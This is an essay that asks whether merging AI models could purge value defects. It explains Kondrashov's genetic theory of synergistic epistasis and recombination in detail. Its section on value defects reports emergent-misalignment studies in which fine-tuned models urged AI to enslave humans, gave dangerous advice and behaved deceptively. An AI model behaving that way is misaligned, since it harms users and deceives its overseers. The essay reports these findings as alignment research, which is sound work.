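# Epistasis among AI value defects and the conditions under which merging models purges them

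## Background: harmful mutations, sex, model merging and value defects

In genetics, two mutations show epistasis when their joint effect differs from what you would expect from their separate effects. Alexey Kondrashov (1982), in *Selection against harmful mutations in large sexual and asexual populations*, calculated that if each additional harmful mutation reduces an organism's fitness by more than the one before, large populations that mix their genes through sex carry fewer harmful mutations, and are fitter on average, than large populations that reproduce by copying. AI developers now combine the weights of several trained models into one, which is a little like sex. Some models have flaws in their values, such as a tendency to give dangerous advice. It is an open question whether such flaws reinforce one another and, if they do, whether merging combined with selection would remove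 them from a family of models.

### Mutation, selection and recombination

A mutation is a change in an organism's genetic material that its descendants can inherit. Baer (2008), in *Does Mutation Rate Depend on Itself?*, notes that the great majority of mutations with detectable effects are harmful. A human child has about 70 new mutations that neither parent had, according to Quanta Magazine's *Missing Mutations Suggest a Reason for Sex*. Geneticists write U for the average number of new harmful mutations per genome per generation, which is smaller than the total because it excludes harmless ones.

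Fitness is an organism's expected number of offspring, usually measured relative to a type with no harmful mutations, whose fitness is set to 1. Carriers of a harmful mutation leave fewer descendants, so the mutation becomes rarer. This process is called selection, and its removal of harmful mutations is called purging. New mutations arise as selection removes old ones, so a population settles at a balance in which the average individual carries some harmful mutations. The resulting reduction in mean fitness is called the mutation load.

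Recombination shuffles the parents' genes during sexual reproduction. A child inherits a given mutation whole or not at all, so two parents with ten harmful mutations each can have one child with six and another with fourteen. A parent that clones itself has offspring with the same ten, plus any new mutations.

### Three ways for harmful changes to combine

Suppose that each of two mutations alone cuts fitness by 10%, to 0.9. If neither affects the other, an organism with both has fitness 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, a fall of 19%. Geneticists call this the multiplicative case. Multiplying fitnesses is the same as adding their logarithms, so on a logarithmic scale of fitness it is additive combination: the two effects simply add. If the double mutant instead has fitness 0.70, the pair does more damage than its members' separate effects predict, and the epistasis is synergistic. At 0.85 the pair does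 less damage than predicted, and the epistasis is antagonistic. As a formula,

ε = ln W₁₂ − ln W₁ − ln W₂,

where W₁ and W₂ are the fitnesses of the single mutants and W₁₂ that of the double mutant. In the example ε is zero at 0.81, about −0.15 at 0.70 and about +0.05 at 0.85. Synergistic epistasis among harmful mutations is thus negative, and antagonistic epistasis positive.

Whether mutations count as synergistic can depend on the scale used to measure fitness. Geneticists who call fitness effects "additive" without naming a scale usually mean plain subtraction, which would predict a fall of 20% for the pair. A double mutant with a fitness of 0.805 therefore shows slight synergy on the log scale and slight antagonism on the plain one. The difference is small for two mutations, but for ten of the same size the multiplicative prediction is a fitness of about 0.35 and the subtractive prediction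 is zero. In the mildest case that Kondrashov considered, every further mutation removes the same absolute amount of fitness. This is already synergistic on the log scale, because the same amount is a growing share of the fitness that remains.

Geneticists differ over which kind of epistasis they call positive and which negative. The usual convention is to call synergistic epistasis negative. *Mutations to Less-Preferred Synonymous Codons in a Highly Expressed Gene* does so for five mutations in one *Escherichia coli* gene, which had a predicted joint fitness of 0.935 and a measured one of 0.812. *Positive Epistasis Drives the Acquisition of Multidrug Resistance* follows the same convention in describing bacteria in which two resistance mutations reduce fitness, on average, by less than twice as much as one. But Chasnov (2000), in *Mutation-Selection Balance, Dominance and the Maintenance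 of Sex*, calls synergistic epistasis positive, so words such as "synergistic" are a safer guide than the signs.

Traits other than fitness can also show epistasis. *On the mechanistic nature of epistasis in a canonical cis-regulatory element* applies the multiplicative definition to how strongly bacteria express a gene. A model's rate of bad behaviour is another such trait, but the direction of synergy is easy to get wrong, because synergy between two defects raises that rate above the prediction and lowers fitness below it.

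### Kondrashov's hypothesis

Sex is a puzzle because a female that clones herself passes all her genes to each offspring, whereas a sexual female passes on half. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, a mutation that causes cloning would be in two individuals in the next generation and four in the one after, doubling until the whole species consisted of clones. Biologists call this the twofold cost of sex, and any explanation of why sex persists has to find a benefit large enough to outweigh it.

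Kondrashov proposed that sex could gain its advantage by helping to remove harmful mutations. Recombination distributes mutations unevenly, so some offspring receive many more than their parents had and others many fewer. If each extra mutation reduces fitness more than the last (synergy), the offspring with many mutations mostly fail to survive or breed, and each failure removes many mutations from the population at once. This argument, also known as the deterministic mutation hypothesis, requires both synergy and a high rate of harmful mutations per genome per generation (U). John Maynard Smith had already concluded that without synergy, when fitnesses multiply (add on the log scale), sex makes no difference to this kind of selection in an infinite population. The mutation rate matters because the benefit of sex grows with the number of mutations to remove. Kondrashov's calculations of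 the load put the advantage of sex above twofold once U exceeds about two. Keightley and Eyre-Walker (2000), in *Deleterious Mutations and the Evolution of Sex*, state the requirement as a U above one.

### Fine-tuning and merging

A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. Fine-tuning can change every weight, but a method that needs fewer computing resources keeps the base model's weights fixed and trains an adapter, a small set of added weights that holds the entire change. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Developers overwhelmingly choose adapters for newer generative models such as Llama 3, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the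 World's Models* (2025), a survey of Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models.

Subtract the base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned model and the result is a task vector, a record of everything fine-tuning changed. Merging makes one model out of several by doing arithmetic on such vectors, with no further training. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, write the basic method, task arithmetic, as

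W_merged = W₀ + λ Σ αᵢ(Wᵢ − W₀),

where W₀ is the base, Wᵢ is the i-th fine-tuned model, and λ and the αᵢ are coefficients that the person merging picks. With λ = 1 and every αᵢ equal to one over the number of parents, this is weight averaging, the simplest merge. Each parent's change is then present in the merged model at a fraction of its original strength. That strength is its dose, running from 0 (absent) to 1 (as in the parent), so averaging two parents gives each change a dose of one half. Task arithmetic need not cut the dose at all. Hitit and colleagues set every coefficient to 1, which puts all the changes in at full strength. A negative coefficient subtracts a change, and Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, notes that subtracting the task vector of a model fine-tuned on toxic text makes the base less toxic.

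Other methods are designed to keep the parents' changes from interfering with one another. TIES-Merging keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, determines whether they mostly raise or lower each weight, and discards those in the other direction. Model Stock averages the parents and then pulls the average back towards the base, and pulls it further when the parents' changes differ more in direction. The choice of method matters for value defects because TIES might delete part of a defect that averaging would only weaken. More elaborate methods do not reliably perform better. Hitit and colleagues used six methods to merge publicly available fine-tunes of four base models, and only task arithmetic reliably improved performance, by limited amounts.

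Merging normally requires models to share a base, somewhat as sexual reproduction requires parents of the same species. Two networks trained from scratch can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, so averaging them can mix unrelated parts. Models fine-tuned from one base keep its order. Their weights also stay close together, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives a bound that shows why this helps. For two fully trained models with weights θ₁ and θ₂, the averaged model's loss (error) exceeds the mean of their two losses by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L limits how sharply the loss can curve.

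Crisostomi puts merges at roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face, and adds that companies often average several fine-tunes for the same task to get their best model. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, however, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models across Hugging Face and found that merges were much rarer than other kinds of derived model. A leaderboard attracts people who want high scores, and merging can add a few points with little compute.

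Developers of large models also merge successive snapshots, or checkpoints, of a single training run. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a released base model that is a weighted average of its last six checkpoints. Merging does not always help. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that none of 22 checkpoint merges was uniformly better than the unmerged model, which the developers kept. In genetic terms, checkpoint merging is extreme inbreeding. The parents share nearly all their history, so a defect from early in the run is present in all of them, and there is no clean copy to include in the average.

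### Value defects and emergent misalignment

A value defect is a model's lasting disposition to act against its intended values, measurable as a rate of bad behaviour on a fixed test. A single bad answer doesn't count, nor does one that a user extracts with a trick prompt. The disposition has to be in the weights, where copies and merged models can inherit it.

The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 examples of code with security holes, given without warning the user. Nothing in the data concerned politics or human welfare. Yet the tuned models recommended that AI enslave humans when asked unrelated questions,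 and they also gave dangerous advice and behaved deceptively. Kowatek's *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code*, a repost of a press report, states that GPT-4o behaved this way about 20% of the time on non-coding questions.

A rate like that depends on both the model and the questions. Questions selected because they draw out bad answers tend to give a higher rate than questions researchers fixed before seeing any results. Comparisons between defects therefore need the same questions and scoring. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) sets out the standard scoring, in which a judge (often another language model) rates each answer for alignment and coherence. The misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers that fall below an alignment threshold. Leaving out incoherent answers keeps gibberish from counting as bad values, which is useful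 when a poor merge may have damaged the model.

Other studies have reproduced the effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code training on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two much larger Qwen models, then put eight of Betley and colleagues' open-ended questions to each model 30 times. Alignment fell in all four. Training on bad data other than code also produces the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes fine-tunes of GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Every fine-tune produced significant misalignment, and subtly wrong answers produced slightly more than obviously wrong ones. Researchers can therefore deliberately make defective models from different kinds of bad data, as geneticists make mutant strains, and then combine them.

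It is less clear what has gone wrong inside such a model. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that fine-tuning removes the restraint that earlier training added, leaving something closer to a plain text predictor. This is still a value defect under the behavioural definition, but the cause could matter for epistasis. If two kinds of bad data each remove the same restraint, the second has little left to remove, so the pair would look antagonistic.

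### How far the analogy goes

| Genetics | AI counterpart | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | A model's weights, or an adapter | Close as a record that descendants inherit; loose because weights are continuous numbers with no separate genes |
| Cloning | Copying or fine-tuning a single parent | Close |
| Mutation | A value defect that a model acquires in fine-tuning | Loose: developers choose the training data, and one round shifts many weights together |
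| Mating | Merging | Loose: a merge can have any number of parents, and averaging blends weights where mating passes on whole genes |
| Selection | People's choices of which models to keep, copy, tune further or merge | Loose: the choices may follow test scores, cost or popularity and ignore values |
| Generation | One round of fine-tuning, merging and choosing | Loose: rounds have no set length, and old models remain available as parents |

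The largest difficulty is in the selection row. A model's fitness is its expected number of copies or descendants, so a popular model can be fit even if it is badly aligned. Crisostomi describes evolutionary merging, in which a search program breeds merged models and keeps those that score well on a chosen dataset, using the score as "fitness". If the dataset consists of Japanese mathematics problems, a defect that leaves mathematical skill intact does not lower a model's score, and selection will not remove it however often the models merge.

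Researchers have studied model families in evolutionary terms. Laufer and colleagues treated the descriptive data that accompany each model as its genes and found that two fine-tunes of one parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern, so change in these families is directional. Laufer and colleagues describe merging as "a form of sexual reproduction with two or more parents" but left merges out of the genetic analysis. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) traces the spread of image-handling models through lineage links, including merging. Neither study measured value defects.

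Biologists have tested the hypothesis in organisms, with mixed results. Mashaal Sohail, Kondrashov and colleagues examined the genomes of about 2,000 people and 300 wild fruit flies, in work that Quanta Magazine covered in 2017. Fewer individuals than expected by chance carried many clearly harmful mutations, as synergy would produce, but the pattern did not extend to the whole genome. Keightley and Eyre-Walker estimated mutation rates in a range of animals and predicted a U far below one in species with short generations, which counts against the hypothesis.

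A literature search in December 2026 found no comparable published test in AI lineages. *Recombination and mutational robustness in neutral fitness landscapes* (2019) discusses the closest work, a simulation by Azevedo and colleagues. The simulation represented each organism's gene network as a matrix of interaction strengths, somewhat like a small layer of neural-network weights, and let the organisms recombine their matrices. The populations became more robust to mutation, and synergistic epistasis emerged as a by-product of recombination.

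## Theory from genetics: when recombination lowers the load of harmful mutations

Two calculations support Kondrashov's hypothesis. The first shows that in a very large population of clones, the mutation load depends only on U, the rate of new harmful mutations. The second shows that with free recombination, the load also depends on how the mutations' effects combine, and that synergy lowers it. Both calculations assume an infinite population, so they miss a benefit of recombination that does not require synergy.

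### A population of clones

Consider a very large population that reproduces by cloning, and suppose that mutation can only make a genome worse. Let p be the share of individuals with no harmful mutations. Their fitness is 1, so if the population's mean fitness is W̄, selection multiplies their share by 1/W̄ each generation. Mutation then takes some of their offspring out of the class. When new mutations arise independently, at an average of U per genome, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that an offspring gets none is exp(−U). The share in the next generation is

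p′ = p × exp(−U) / W̄.

At equilibrium p′ equals p, so W̄ = exp(−U). If U is 1, mean fitness settles at 0.37 and the load is 0.63.

This calculation does not use the fitness of individuals with one, two or twenty mutations, so epistasis does not change the result. Stronger selection against each mutation also keeps mutations rarer, and the two effects cancel. Barton (2010), in *Mutation and the evolution of recombination*, traces the result to a 1966 paper by Motoo Kimura and Takeo Maruyama.

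The argument also works without a mutation-free class, because Kondrashov's proof uses whichever surviving class has the fewest mutations. For example, if every genome with fewer than 20 mutations is equally fit and every genome with 20 or more dies, clones accumulate mutations until all the survivors have exactly 19. Any offspring with a new mutation then dies. A fraction exp(−U) of offspring have no new mutations and survive, so mean fitness is again exp(−U).

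### Free recombination

This argument fails under sexual reproduction, because two parents with mutations in different places can have a child with none, so the best class no longer has to replace itself from its own offspring. We can instead use the balance in n̄, the mean number of mutations per individual. Mutation raises n̄ by U every generation, and at equilibrium selection lowers it by the same amount.

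Selection can lower n̄ only if individuals differ in their number of mutations and the differences affect fitness. When selection is weak, the fall per generation is roughly the variance in the number of mutations multiplied by the slope of log fitness, which is the proportional cost of one more mutation. Let an individual with n mutations have log fitness

ln W = −c n^k,

where c sets how severe the mutations are and k sets the epistasis. With k = 1 the effects add on the log scale. Values above 1 give synergy and values below 1 give antagonism. For an average individual, the cost of one more mutation is c k n̄^(k−1).

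If recombination scatters many rare mutations independently of one another, the number per individual is roughly Poisson, and the variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean. Selection therefore removes n̄ × c k n̄^(k−1), or c k n̄^k, mutations per generation. Setting this equal to U gives

c n̄^k ≈ U/k.

The left-hand side is the log fitness an average individual has lost. Mean log fitness is therefore about −U/k, and mean fitness is about exp(−U/k). As with clones, neither depends on c.

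When U = 1, the clones' mean fitness is 0.37. The sexual population's mean fitness is also 0.37 with k = 1, so sex brings no gain. The sexual population's mean rises to 0.61 with k = 2 and to 0.78 with k = 4, but with k = 1/2 it falls to 0.14, below that of the clones.

Synergy helps lower the load because the speed at which selection removes mutations depends on how much the next mutation would reduce fitness, whereas the load is the total reduction from the mutations already present. Suppose k = 2 and c = 0.0005, so that a first mutation reduces fitness by only 0.05%. At equilibrium the average individual has about 32 mutations, which have reduced its fitness by an average of about 1.6% each, while one more would reduce it by about 3.2%.

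Barton makes the same point with a graph of log mean fitness against n̄. If effects are multiplicative, the graph is a straight line and the load is U on the log scale. If the curve starts flat and then steepens, it can reach the slope needed for equilibrium before fitness has fallen far. In Barton's example, which uses a very sharp curve and a U of 10, about a fifth of offspring survive, compared with about one in 22,000 under multiplicative effects.

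### Where the approximation fails

The formula exp(−U/k) works best when individuals have many mutations of small effect. At the opposite extreme, where any single mutation is lethal, all survivors are mutation-free. Recombination therefore has no mutations to reshuffle, and mean fitness is exp(−U) in both sexual and clonal populations.

*Mutation load under additive fitness effects* (Bergen, 2015) shows how the approximation gets worse between these extremes. In Bergen's model, each mutation subtracts a fixed amount s from fitness, which is the mildest kind of synergy that Kondrashov considered. One more mutation therefore reduces fitness by s/W̄ as a proportion of the mean, and the balance becomes n̄ s/W̄ = U. Since W̄ = 1 − s n̄, mean fitness is 1/(1 + U). For U = 2.2, an estimate of the human rate, that is 0.31, compared with exp(−U) = 0.11 when effects multiply. Bergen then ran the full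 model until fitness stopped changing. With s = 0.01 mean fitness was 0.298, close to the formula, but as s rose towards 1 it fell to exp(−U).

The formula also fails when epistasis is very sharp, because it assumes that the slope of log fitness is much the same for everyone near the average number of mutations. That assumption breaks down when fitness drops abruptly past a threshold. As k grows, exp(−U/k) approaches 1, which implies that the load disappears, but some load remains because individuals differ in their number of mutations and some always exceed the threshold.

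The third weakness is the assumption that mutations are independent after recombination. Synergy makes the variance in the number of mutations per individual smaller than the mean, so selection removes fewer mutations than the formula predicts and the true load is somewhat higher. Antagonism makes the variance larger, so 0.14 for k = 1/2 is too pessimistic. Both errors come from associations between mutations, without which recombination would have no effect.

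### How synergy creates associations between mutations

Take two sites in the genome, each with a harmful mutation that half the population has. Single mutants have fitness 0.9 and double mutants 0.7. If the mutations start out independent, a quarter of individuals have neither mutation, half have one and a quarter have both. After one round of selection the shares are 28.6%, 51.4% and 20.0%.

Each mutation is now in 45.7% of individuals, and if the two were still independent, 20.9% of individuals would have both. The actual figure is lower because synergy made selection against double mutants especially strong. Geneticists call an association between mutations linkage disequilibrium, and this one is negative because the mutations occur together less often than expected by chance. They would have stayed independent if the double mutant's fitness had been 0.81, the multiplicative value, and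 would have occurred together more often than expected by chance if it had been 0.85. *Deleterious Mutations, Variable Epistatic Interactions, and the Evolution of Recombination* (Otto and Feldman, 1997) describes the same pattern at the long-run balance between mutation and selection, where the disequilibrium between two sites is negative under synergy and positive under antagonism.

Negative disequilibrium makes later selection less effective. The good version of one site tends to occur with the bad version of the other, so individuals vary less in their total number of mutations. In the example, the variance of that number is 0.478, but it would be 0.496 if the sites were independent. Recombination between unlinked sites halves the disequilibrium each generation. It restores part of the lost variance by turning some pairs of single mutants into one individual with no mutations and one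 with both.

Recombination slightly lowers the next generation's mean fitness, to 0.8881 compared with 0.8886 without it, because the extra double mutants lose more fitness than the extra mutation-free individuals gain. After selection, however, the recombining population has fewer mutations, an average of 0.834 per individual against 0.836. These differences are tiny for two sites and one generation, but over many sites and generations they add up to the gap between exp(−U) and exp(−U/k).

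Under antagonism, the opposite happens. Mutations cluster in the same individuals, so the number of mutations per individual varies more than it would by chance. Recombination then breaks up clusters that selection could have removed together.

### Kondrashov's model and truncation selection

Kondrashov's 1982 paper started from doubts about multiplicative fitness, under which each further mutation removes a smaller absolute amount than the last. The biologist Ernst Mayr had suggested that three harmful genes costing 1% each would together cost perhaps 10%. Kondrashov therefore gave an individual with i mutations the fitness

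1 − (i/T)^a,

where T is the number of mutations at which fitness reaches zero. With a = 1 fitness falls in a straight line. With a = 2 it falls slowly and then faster. As a becomes very large the curve turns into a cliff, and everyone with fewer than T mutations is equally fit. Selection of this last kind is called truncation selection.

The population is infinite, all mutations are equally harmful, and none are linked. A child of parents with n and m mutations inherits each of the n + m with probability one half. Kondrashov ran the equations on a computer until the distribution of mutations stopped changing, which took between 20 and 500 generations. With T = 20 the mean fitnesses were:

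| U | Clones, any selection | Sex, straight line (a = 1) | Sex, a = 2 | Sex, truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.067 |

The sexual population is fitter in every case and has fewer mutations. With U = 2 and truncation, sexual individuals average 16 mutations, and clones average 19. The relative advantage of sex grows quickly with U. At U = 8 with truncation it is about two-hundredfold, although 93% of the sexual offspring still die.

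Sexual populations also do better when each mutation does less harm. Under truncation at U = 2, raising T from 20 to 80, so that it takes four times as many mutations to kill, increases sexual fitness from 0.66 to 0.85, while clonal fitness stays at 0.14.

Kondrashov also solved a simpler version of the truncation model, in which recombination makes the mutations fully independent every generation. For U = 2 and T = 20, it gives a fitness of 0.72, compared with 0.66 in the fuller model. At U = 8 it gives 0.12, nearly twice the 0.067 in the table. Ignoring the disequilibrium that survives recombination therefore overestimates fitness, by a much larger proportion when there are many mutations.

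*Deleterious mutations as an evolutionary factor. 1. The advantage of recombination* (Kondrashov, 1984) identifies U/√T as the important quantity under truncation selection. The average individual has somewhat fewer than T mutations, so the standard deviation of the number of mutations is roughly √T. The ratio is thus the number of standard deviations by which selection must shift the average each generation to offset new mutations. If it exceeds 2, at least 95% of offspring must die. At U = 2 and T = 20, it is about 0.45.

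A little recombination gives most of the benefit. In the 1984 model, with U = 2 and T = 20, mean fitness is 0.135 when chromosomes never exchange segments. A single crossover per genome raises it to 0.619. Three crossovers give 0.639, fifteen give 0.656, and unlimited recombination gives 0.662.

Truncation selection can also use a relative threshold, as when a breeder always keeps the best fifth of a herd. Kondrashov considers a population in which everyone with more than the average number of mutations dies. Under this rule, clones accumulate mutations without limit because the threshold rises with the average, but in a sexual population the number levels off. Barton points out that when a fixed fraction survives, there is no clear upper limit to the mutation rate that a sexual population can tolerate, but that it is also unclear what the load then means for absolute survival.

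Truncation selection works less well when it acts on another trait as well as harmful mutations. Barton models selection on the sum of a useful trait and the number of harmful mutations, where a fifth of individuals survive each generation and U is 10. An individual with a high value of the trait can survive with more mutations. Survivors with the best trait values therefore tend to have more mutations, with a correlation of 21% between the two. This substantially slows improvement in the trait, and the trait partly shields the mutations from selection.

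### How high U must be to pay for sex

To outweigh its twofold disadvantage, sex must make a population more than twice as fit as clones. It can at most raise mean fitness from exp(−U) to nearly 1, a factor of exp(U). However strong the synergy between harmful mutations, this factor exceeds 2 only if the mutation rate U is above ln 2, or about 0.69.

Under realistic synergy, recombination needs a higher mutation rate U to gain a twofold advantage. Under the approximation exp(−U/k), the advantage passes two at U = 0.92 for k = 4 and at U = 1.39 for k = 2. If fitness falls linearly with the number of mutations, the threshold is about 1.7 when each mutation has a very small effect and nearer 2 when twenty mutations are lethal. Keightley and Eyre-Walker's threshold of 1 therefore suits strong synergy, while Kondrashov's threshold of 2 suits the weakest kind.

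These thresholds come from comparing populations at equilibrium. A new clone starts with its founder's mutations and takes generations to build up its full load. Kondrashov therefore simulated direct competition, giving the clones twice the sexual population's reproductive rate. The clones replaced the sexual population unless its equilibrium advantage was above two. In the run he shows in detail, U was 2 and fitness fell linearly with the number of mutations. The clone's founders had 10 mutations each, slightly fewer than the sexual average of about 12, but the clone still lost.

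In 1988 Kondrashov reversed the argument. As Barton recounts it, a species can tolerate a harmful mutation rate (U) above about one only if it has both sex and synergy between mutations, since the load would otherwise be too great. A high measured mutation rate would then be evidence of synergy, with no need to measure epistasis directly. For humans, Bergen calculates that with U = 2.2 and multiplicative effects (no synergy), each woman would need about 18 children for two to survive selection, a birth rate that few human populations have come close to.

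Bergen lists explanations other than synergy for how a population could tolerate a high U. Harmful mutations may reduce the number of offspring an individual produces instead of killing the offspring, or selection may remove eggs and sperm that carry them. Competition may also be relative, so that the individuals with the fewest mutations in the population do as well as a mutation-free one would. The load in deaths would then be much smaller than the formula implies. A high U therefore makes synergy more plausible but does not prove it.

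There is also no general theoretical reason to expect synergy. One argument for it is that organisms evolve safety margins, so a moderate loss of function does little harm but a larger one does a lot. Barton finds that some models behave this way, but models of metabolism give mixed results and none supports synergy as a general rule. Experiments on organisms have found both synergy and antagonism.

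### Finite populations: a benefit without synergy

In a finite population, recombination can help remove harmful mutations even when they are not synergistic. In an infinite population at equilibrium, it generally helps only when they are synergistic, although in species with two copies of each gene, sex can also lower the load without synergy if the mutations are nearly recessive, meaning that a single copy does little harm.

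The result exp(−U) requires the fittest class of clones to survive indefinitely. Suppose each mutation multiplies fitness by 1 − s. The number of mutations per clone is then Poisson with a mean of U/s, so the mutation-free share is exp(−U/s). With U = 1 and s = 0.01, that share is exp(−100), or about 4 in 10^44. No real population is large enough to contain one such individual. Recombination can recreate the fittest class after it disappears, but clones cannot, so the next-best class becomes the fittest until it disappears in turn. This process, called Muller's ratchet, steadily drives fitness below the level that the infinite-population model predicts.

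Gessler and Xu (1999), in *On the evolution of recombination and meiosis*, simulated the ratchet in populations of 1,000 with multiplicative fitness. They introduced an allele (a version of a gene) that made its carriers exchange genetic material, and recorded how often it spread to the whole population. At a mutation rate of U = 0.1, an allele that caused an average of 0.2 crossovers per genome spread to the whole population about three times as often as a neutral control (a probability of 0.0033 per introduction, against 0.0011). An allele for two crossovers did not do detectably better than the control. At a lower mutation rate, 0.0033, the expected size of the best class was about 500 individuals, so the ratchet did not threaten it and recombination had no advantage. Gessler and Xu extend the argument mathematically to populations of billions, because the size of the best class shrinks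 exponentially as U/s grows.

In a finite population without synergy, recombination keeps mean fitness from falling below exp(−U), whereas in Kondrashov's model, which has synergy, it raises mean fitness above that level.

The ratchet is an extreme case of the Hill–Robertson effect. In a finite population, chance constantly creates associations between mutations, because each new mutation arises in one particular genome, with whatever else that genome contains. These associations average out to zero, but selection affects positive and negative ones differently. When chance puts good versions of two genes together, the combination spreads quickly and the variation is used up. If a good version is paired with a bad one, their effects roughly cancel, so selection has little to act on and the association persists. Negative disequilibrium therefore accumulates, as it does under synergy, and recombination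 is useful for the same reason. Barton also describes the effect in terms of a single gene, whose fate depends partly on the luck of its genetic background. This extra randomness weakens selection on the gene.

Calculations for two genes suggested that the resulting advantage of recombination would be very weak, but Peter Keightley and Sarah Otto (2006) simulated populations with harmful mutations at many sites and no epistasis, and found that the advantage grew with the number of sites. Mark Iles and colleagues had found a similar result in 2003 for existing variation, holding the total variance in fitness fixed. Barton reviews both studies and notes that no theory yet accounted for the strength of the effect. Overall, he judges drift to be a more general source of negative disequilibrium than epistasis, though the mutation rate limits the benefit from either source and is probably too low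 in many organisms to explain their high rates of recombination.

### When genes for more recombination spread

Recombination can benefit a population even if a gene that increases recombination, called a modifier, would not spread in it. Whether a modifier spreads depends only on how the genomes carrying it fare, so the conditions for its spread are considerably narrower than those for a benefit to the population. The strictest condition is that synergy between harmful mutations must be weak.

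The two-site example shows why. Recombination replaces two single mutants, each with fitness 0.9, with one mutation-free individual and one double mutant. If the double mutant has a fitness of 0.70, average fitness falls from 0.9 to 0.85, so the modifier's immediate descendants are less fit on average. The modifier benefits later, when selection favours the mutation-free genomes it helped create. But an unlinked modifier passes into a different genetic background half the time in each generation, so it is soon separated from those genomes.

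Otto and Feldman calculate the result for a modifier on a different chromosome from the genes it affects. When single mutants have fitness 0.9, more recombination evolves only if the double mutant's fitness is between 0.78 and 0.81, so a double mutant at 0.70 has too much synergy. When single mutants have fitness 0.99, the range shrinks to 0.9798–0.9801. If the modifier is close to the other genes, with a recombination rate of 0.1 between them, the lower limit for single mutants at 0.9 drops from 0.78 to 0.65, and more recombination evolves even with the double mutant at 0.70. Antagonism always selects for less recombination, however tight the linkage.

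Barton (1995), in *A general model for the evolution of recombination*, expresses the conflict in one formula. For an unlinked modifier that raises recombination by an amount δr, and epistasis between pairs of genes, the strength of selection on the modifier is

−(v₁ + 4V₂/3) δr.

Here v₁ is the change that disequilibrium makes to the variance in log fitness due to the separate effects of genes. It is negative when disequilibrium hides variation from selection. V₂ is the variance due to epistasis, which is never negative and rises with the square of the epistasis. The modifier spreads only if v₁ outweighs V₂.

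A high mutation rate (U) makes the condition easier to meet. Otto and Feldman illustrate this with a curve fitted to fruit-fly data, in which a fly with n mutations has fitness 1 − 0.014n − 0.011n². The first mutation lowers fitness by 2.5% and the second lowers it by disproportionately more, so the synergy is too strong for an unlinked modifier that increases recombination to spread. In flies that already have five mutations, a sixth lowers fitness by about 21%, and the extra damage from combining it with a seventh is small by comparison. A higher U puts more mutations into the average genome, which moves the population to the part of the curve where recombination can evolve.

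The same conflict occurs under truncation selection. Recombination widens the spread of mutation numbers without changing the average. If the average offspring is below the truncation threshold, a wider spread puts more offspring above it, but if the average is already above the threshold, a wider spread puts more below it. Kondrashov found in the 1984 model that selection for recombination is negligible, and sometimes negative, when U/√T is below 0.35, and becomes considerable above 0.5. The number of chromosomes also matters, because inheriting whole chromosomes independently already shuffles much of the genome. With U = 8 and T = 80, an allele for free recombination had a 64% advantage over one that prevented crossing over when the genome was a single chromosome, but only a 4% advantage when it was divided into sixteen.

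In Kondrashov's models fitness depends only on the number of mutations, so every pair interacts in the same way. Real pairs are unlikely to be so uniform. Two mutations in one biochemical pathway may interact strongly, while two in unrelated pathways may hardly interact at all. Barton's 1995 analysis allows interactions to differ, and Otto and Feldman use it to show that such variation works against recombination even when the average pair is synergistic. Let e be a pair's departure from the multiplicative prediction divided by the product of the two single costs. An unlinked modifier for more recombination can spread only if

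3 × mean(e) + variance(e) + mean(e)² < 0.

If the mean epistasis is −1, the variance must be less than 2 for recombination to evolve. If half the pairs have e = 0 and half have e = −2, the variance is 1 and recombination can evolve. If half have e = +1 and half have e = −3, the mean is still −1 but the variance is 4, so recombination cannot evolve. Variation in epistasis makes it harder for a modifier that increases recombination to spread, because breaking up combinations that selection has built lowers fitness whether the epistasis behind them is synergistic or antagonistic, but only synergistic epistasis provides the compensating benefit.

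Variation in e greatly raises the mutation rate required for recombination to evolve. Using a fitness curve based on fruit-fly data, Otto and Feldman find that free recombination evolves once U exceeds 0.288 if all pairs interact alike. The threshold rises to 0.442 if the variance of e equals the size of its mean, and to 0.905 if the variance is twice that size. At three times, no mutation rate is high enough. Average synergy among mutations is therefore not enough to predict whether recombination will evolve.

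This conclusion concerns modifiers and does not cancel the benefit to the population. If something other than natural selection sets the recombination rate, the modifier's problems disappear and only the effect on the load remains. *Selection for sex in finite populations* models a gene that changes how much an organism invests in sexual reproduction, and finds that indirect selection on this gene differs from indirect selection on a recombination modifier, even in organisms with one copy of each gene. In *Experimental tests on the evolution of sex and recombination*, Parée and Teotónio review laboratory experiments in which recombination speeds adaptation by reducing interference between genes but can also break up combinations that selection maintains.

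### Neutral mutations

The result exp(−U) for clones has another weakness, which does not depend on population size. The derivation assumes a single best genotype and a constant rate, U, at which offspring depart from it. But many genotypes may be equally fit and differ in how many of their possible mutations are harmful, in which case U is not constant. Lineages in a robust region of genotype space, where fewer mutations are harmful, lose fewer offspring. They therefore become more common, and the population's average rate of harmful mutation falls.

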